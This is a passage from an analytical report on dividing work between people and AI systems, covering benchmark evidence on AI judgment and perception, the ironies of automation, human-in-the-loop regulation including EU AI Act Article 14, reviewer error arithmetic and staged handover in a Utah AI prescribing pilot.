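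The 1951 claim that a machine tries only the solutions its designer planned for no longer holds for these models, since nobody gave them a plan for each game. Improvisation therefore no longer belongs only in the human column. The models did have help, however, because the 99.9 percent depended on software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. A game also has fixed rules and a way to win, whereas an air traffic controller with a closed runway and an aircraft short of fuel may have neither.

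### Judgment

Judgment in the 1951 sense, which means using past experience in a situation not quite like any before it, is harder to test. In one example, choosing which research to pursue, the evidence still favours people.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test included only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

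Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

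But the test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53 percent before discussion, and it reached 77 percent only after Baig and colleagues discarded the less confident and closer cases. A fairer comparison would carry out both proposals and see which one worked, but that would be slow and expensive.

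*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it scores AI agents by how closely their research proposals resemble what a human research community goes on to do. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short. But experts also rated proposals without knowing who wrote them, and they marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which makes it less likely that the agents had found good directions that people overlooked. The agents mainly struggled to turn a promising direction into a concrete approach.

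Neither test closely resembles an air traffic emergency, but the results suggest that machines have improved less at judgment than at improvisation, at least where nobody can quickly check the answer.

### Perception and routine work

Respondents in 2015 rated machines better than humans at perception, yet AI models now make many of their most elementary mistakes there. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers given by 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

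Other tests show the same weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each had three tries at 2,876 visual questions, and all eight failed every time on 16 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra, added after that count, led in about half of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model in some, including colour perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by cause and attributes 53 percent to visual perception and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. The most common single mistake was missing the visual clue that settled the question.

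On some visual tasks, though, the models are ahead. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about where objects are in real scenes. On questions that compared positions, such as which object was closer, people answered 87 percent correctly and GPT-6 Astra 94 percent. On questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, people scored 71 percent and the model 86 percent. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are approximate. Still, "perceive patterns of light or sound" is now too broad a category to assign to either people or machines.

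The machines' column has changed too. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues could expect machines to make fewer errors than people at routine tasks and to respond more uniformly. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the study's easy questions correctly on one try. But when models had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent, and some weaker models scored below 20 percent.

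If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four questions in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). Most of the fall to 85.8 percent could therefore come from random mistakes, and a person who was right 97 percent of the time would show nearly the same fall. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which models were likely to make mistakes, so their figures do not show how often models fail at routine office work.

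But the machines of 1951 were reliable in a way these models are not. A working calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time. Designers can still use calculators, and so can AI models, but designers can no longer assume that every machine will give uniform results on a routine task.

### When the AI calls on the person

Most writers on function allocation, including the critics, assumed that a human designer would divide the work. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, propose letting the AI divide it. In their system the AI breaks a job into steps and does most of them itself. It calls on a person, much as it might call on a calculator, when the person has an ability it lacks, knows something it cannot know, or has the authority to decide.

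Tang and colleagues tried this with 32 people, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each person also did a similar task with an ordinary AI assistant, directing the work themselves. The travel plans scored 86.7 percent for accuracy when the AI was in charge and 72.7 percent when the person was. Human raters also preferred the AI-led stories, and writing them took less mental effort. The experiment was small, and the AI-led system also guided people step by step and encouraged them, so better questions and a friendlier manner may explain part of the gain. Some participants said they felt "carried along".

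The AI still compares abilities to divide the work, so it applies a version of the Fitts list task by task. But two of its three reasons for calling on a person don't depend on who performs better. A traveller knows whether she would pay more to avoid a night flight, and the money is hers to spend. A more capable AI might guess her preferences more accurately, but it would still need her permission to buy the ticket.

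## What the dispute implies for human oversight of AI

When a machine does most of a task, the people who remain usually oversee it by watching for faults, approving decisions or standing by to take over. In their 1951 report, Fitts and his colleagues doubted that people could do this well and thought machines should monitor humans instead. Many later designers had humans monitor machines, and lawmakers now often require this.

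### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of what goes wrong when people monitor automated systems. It deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants. An engineer installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this check "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. And if the engineer brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a poor standard to check it by.

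Bainbridge's argument is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. An air traffic controller who could not compute the best landing order for twenty aircraft can still see that two of them are about to collide. The argument applies best where a wrong answer looks much like a right one, as when a computer predicts which prisoners will reoffend.

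Bainbridge's point about skill is harder to answer. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth. Because such skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails, and failures tend to need more skill than usual. The expert also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have the same skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

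Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's research as showing that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, which overstates the modest decline he measured. But her practical advice does not depend on the exact figure. She recommended alarms, regular spells of manual control or simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is cheap and safe. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down this way, so a person or a machine has to keep flying it.

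### Supervising by exception

One way to spare people the tedium is to have them step in only when something unusual happens. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed this for air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases.

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) described a test of the idea with four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. Dekker and Woods taught the group the proposed rules and showed them a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

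One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have overwhelmed the controllers with messages. They considered directing only the nearest aircraft, but that would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace. They couldn't issue a useful warning because they didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one of them asked whether they had to do anything.

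Dekker and Woods concluded that controllers in this role face a double bind. If they intervene early, they have little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft. If they wait for evidence, they may have too little time to help. An alarm does not solve this, because somebody has to set its threshold, and it will tend to go off too early or too late. Controllers may not learn from experience, since an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary.

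The study was very small and used still pictures with no time limit. It also didn't run the same incident under the ordinary rules, so some of the difficulty may have come from the silent aircraft rather than the new role. But the dilemma is plausible well beyond aviation. Someone supervising an AI agent on a long software task can stop it early and perhaps waste good work, or stop it late and have to undo the damage. Dekker and Woods suggested that the machine should continuously report how hard the task is for it, so that the supervisor can investigate a problem before having to take over.

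### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers seldom start from this research. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argued that lawmakers often try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the decision. The professors called this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, and defined a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. By one count they cite, more than forty government policies require human involvement in or oversight of algorithms.

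Algorithms are fast and consistent but handle unusual cases badly, while people are flexible but slow and inconsistent. A lawmaker who therefore expects the two together to be fast, consistent and flexible is making a version of the substitution myth's mistake, by assuming that each will perform as it did alone. When they are combined, the person may slow the algorithm down and make its decisions less consistent, and the algorithm may work too fast for the person to judge each case properly.

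People overseeing a machine may fail to overrule its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. They may also face outside pressure. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it says the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so doctors may have little practical freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

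Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the screens people see, their training and workload, and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine. They thought even the most advanced AI failed quickly when a task changed slightly, which is much less true of the models of 2026. But their advice does not depend on that claim, and better AI can make the reviewer's job harder by leaving fewer and subtler errors to find.

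### What the person is there to do

They also complain that lawmakers rarely say what the added person is for, and they list nine possible roles. The last column below is this report's addition and shows whether each role requires the person to be better than the machine at something.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Must the person outperform the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a decision to the individual case | Yes, in at least some cases |
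| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only a machine that has failed |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No, but they must understand it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | No |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | No, but they need real power over the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | No |
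| Friction | Slow the system down | No, being slower is the purpose |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Perhaps, at dealing with people |

A comparison of abilities therefore bears directly on the corrective role and much less on most of the other roles. Better machines weaken the case for having humans correct them. But someone who believes that only a human should send another human to prison will not change their mind because an algorithm predicts reoffending more accurately.

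These other roles can still have drawbacks. If doctors make a decision worse, keeping them involved to protect their jobs could harm patients. Holding a person accountable is fair only if they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. Otherwise they may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so shields the system and the people who built it.

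### When a reviewer makes things worse

Evidence is mixed on how well human oversight works when its purpose is to correct errors. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewed them, according to Crootof and colleagues. Officials may have reviewed different kinds of cases from those they left to the machine, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Still, even a mediocre reviewer can help when a system makes this many errors.

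*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, which make up most oversight.

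*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that found a much bigger gap. In it, 1,298 members of the public were given medical scenarios. The AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when working alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using their usual sources. Those using the models often left out details that the models needed. The participants were not trained overseers, and newer models may ask better questions, so the gap is a poor guide to how well a doctor would do. But the experiment shows that much of a capable model's accuracy can be lost when a person uses it.

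A careful reviewer can add more errors than they remove, as an example with invented figures shows. An AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches 7 of the 10 errors but also wrongly overrules 5 percent of the 990 correct decisions, which adds 49.5 new errors. The total rises from 10 to 52.5. The table shows what happens when some of the figures change.

| Situation | AI errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors added | Final errors |
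|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 7 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Reviewer catches every error | 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Reviewer approves everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer overrules only 0.5% of correct decisions | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| AI makes ten times as many errors | 100 | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| Reviewer sees only 50 flagged cases, which contain 8 errors | 10 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With the original AI and a catch rate of 70 percent, *f* must be below about 0.7 percent. If the reviewer stays the same, review helps only if the AI gets at least 67 decisions in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who reduced errors when the AI was poor can therefore add errors once the AI improves,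 even with the same catch and overrule rates.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. In the original case the reviewer adds about seven errors for each one they catch, so review is still worthwhile if an AI error does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful overruling. That could easily be true if the AI's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans.

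The example also complicates the usual warnings about automation bias. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 10 errors, compared with the diligent reviewer's 53. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious helps only if it makes them better at telling good decisions from bad ones. Crootof and colleagues describe a fatal collision to which distrust contributed. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had found its new navigation system unreliable, so he often ran it in a backup manual mode. He did not know that this disabled safeguards that controlled who was steering. In 2017 the crew lost track of which station had control, and the ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

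### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft as an example of what not to do. The draft divided duties between the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, so nobody was responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. The organisations had to follow the builder's instructions, but they did not have to train the overseer, give that person authority or prevent fatigue. Crootof and colleagues also feared that giving the overseer so much to understand and control might overload them or set them up for blame.

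The final law addresses some of these criticisms. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. The draft would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The adopted version, on the Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the builder to enable them to "properly understand" the relevant ones, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. But neither article limits workload or hours, and the division between builders and users remains.

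Article 14 also requires builders to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a person can know about the bias and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong. Awareness is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has settled when oversight counts as effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

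A more specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must each confirm it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker, as in the example above, accepts 30 percent of wrong matches and rejects 5 percent of correct ones. If they judge independently, both accept a wrong match 9 percent of the time, and at least one of them rejects a correct match nearly 10 percent of the time. This is a sensible trade if a false match could lead to an innocent person being detained. But two people looking at the same photographs and the same high-confidence output will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the protection is likely to be weaker than these figures suggest.

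None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, which concerns quality management. The delay leaves time to test forms of oversight before the law requires them.

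### Handing over in stages

A state-approved trial in Utah changes the human's role as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample.

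At first the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, but in the later stage can only correct it afterwards or notice a pattern of bad prescriptions. In the terms of the Fitts list, the function moves from shared control towards the machine, but the move can be informed by results from the pilot rather than by a general statement about machines.

The early stages provide less evidence than they may seem to. An AI that makes a serious error in one case in 100 has a 37 percent chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Over 500 patients, the chance falls below 1 percent. These figures assume that the physician notices every error, and they don't account for unusual patients who have not yet appeared. The later sampling therefore matters, particularly if the company changes the AI or different kinds of patients start to use it.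 Physicians who also see patients themselves would at least keep their skills, which Bainbridge's plant operators could not do.

How much a person should hand over to an AI also depends on whether they can tell the cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically. The delegate is an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice. The person sees some features of a case and the AI sees others. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, and the person must either hand over the whole category or keep it.

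Suppose a doctor sees 100 rashes that look alike to her, of which 80 are common and 20 are rare. The AI would treat 78 of the common ones and 10 of the rare ones correctly, while she would treat 68 of the common ones and 17 of the rare ones correctly.

| Who decides | Common cases correct | Rare cases correct | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides all | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85 |
| AI decides all | 78 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 88 |
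| AI takes common cases, doctor takes rare ones | 78 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 95 |

If she cannot distinguish the two kinds, her best choice is to hand over all 100, which gives 88 correct decisions. The split that the Fitts list seems to recommend would give 95, but she cannot carry it out, even if she knows exactly how good she and the AI are at each kind.

Greenwood and colleagues show that the AI with the best results on its own may therefore be a poor delegate. If travellers never let an AI book their business trips, its designer should improve its choices for personal trips, even if this makes it worse at business travel. Greenwood and colleagues also prove that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for several special cases. Their model leaves out review of the AI's decisions, and they assume that people know how well the AI performs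 in each category, which a new user will not. In the rash example, a test that let the doctor recognise the rare rashes would produce seven more correct decisions without any change to the AI, and might be more useful than improving the AI.
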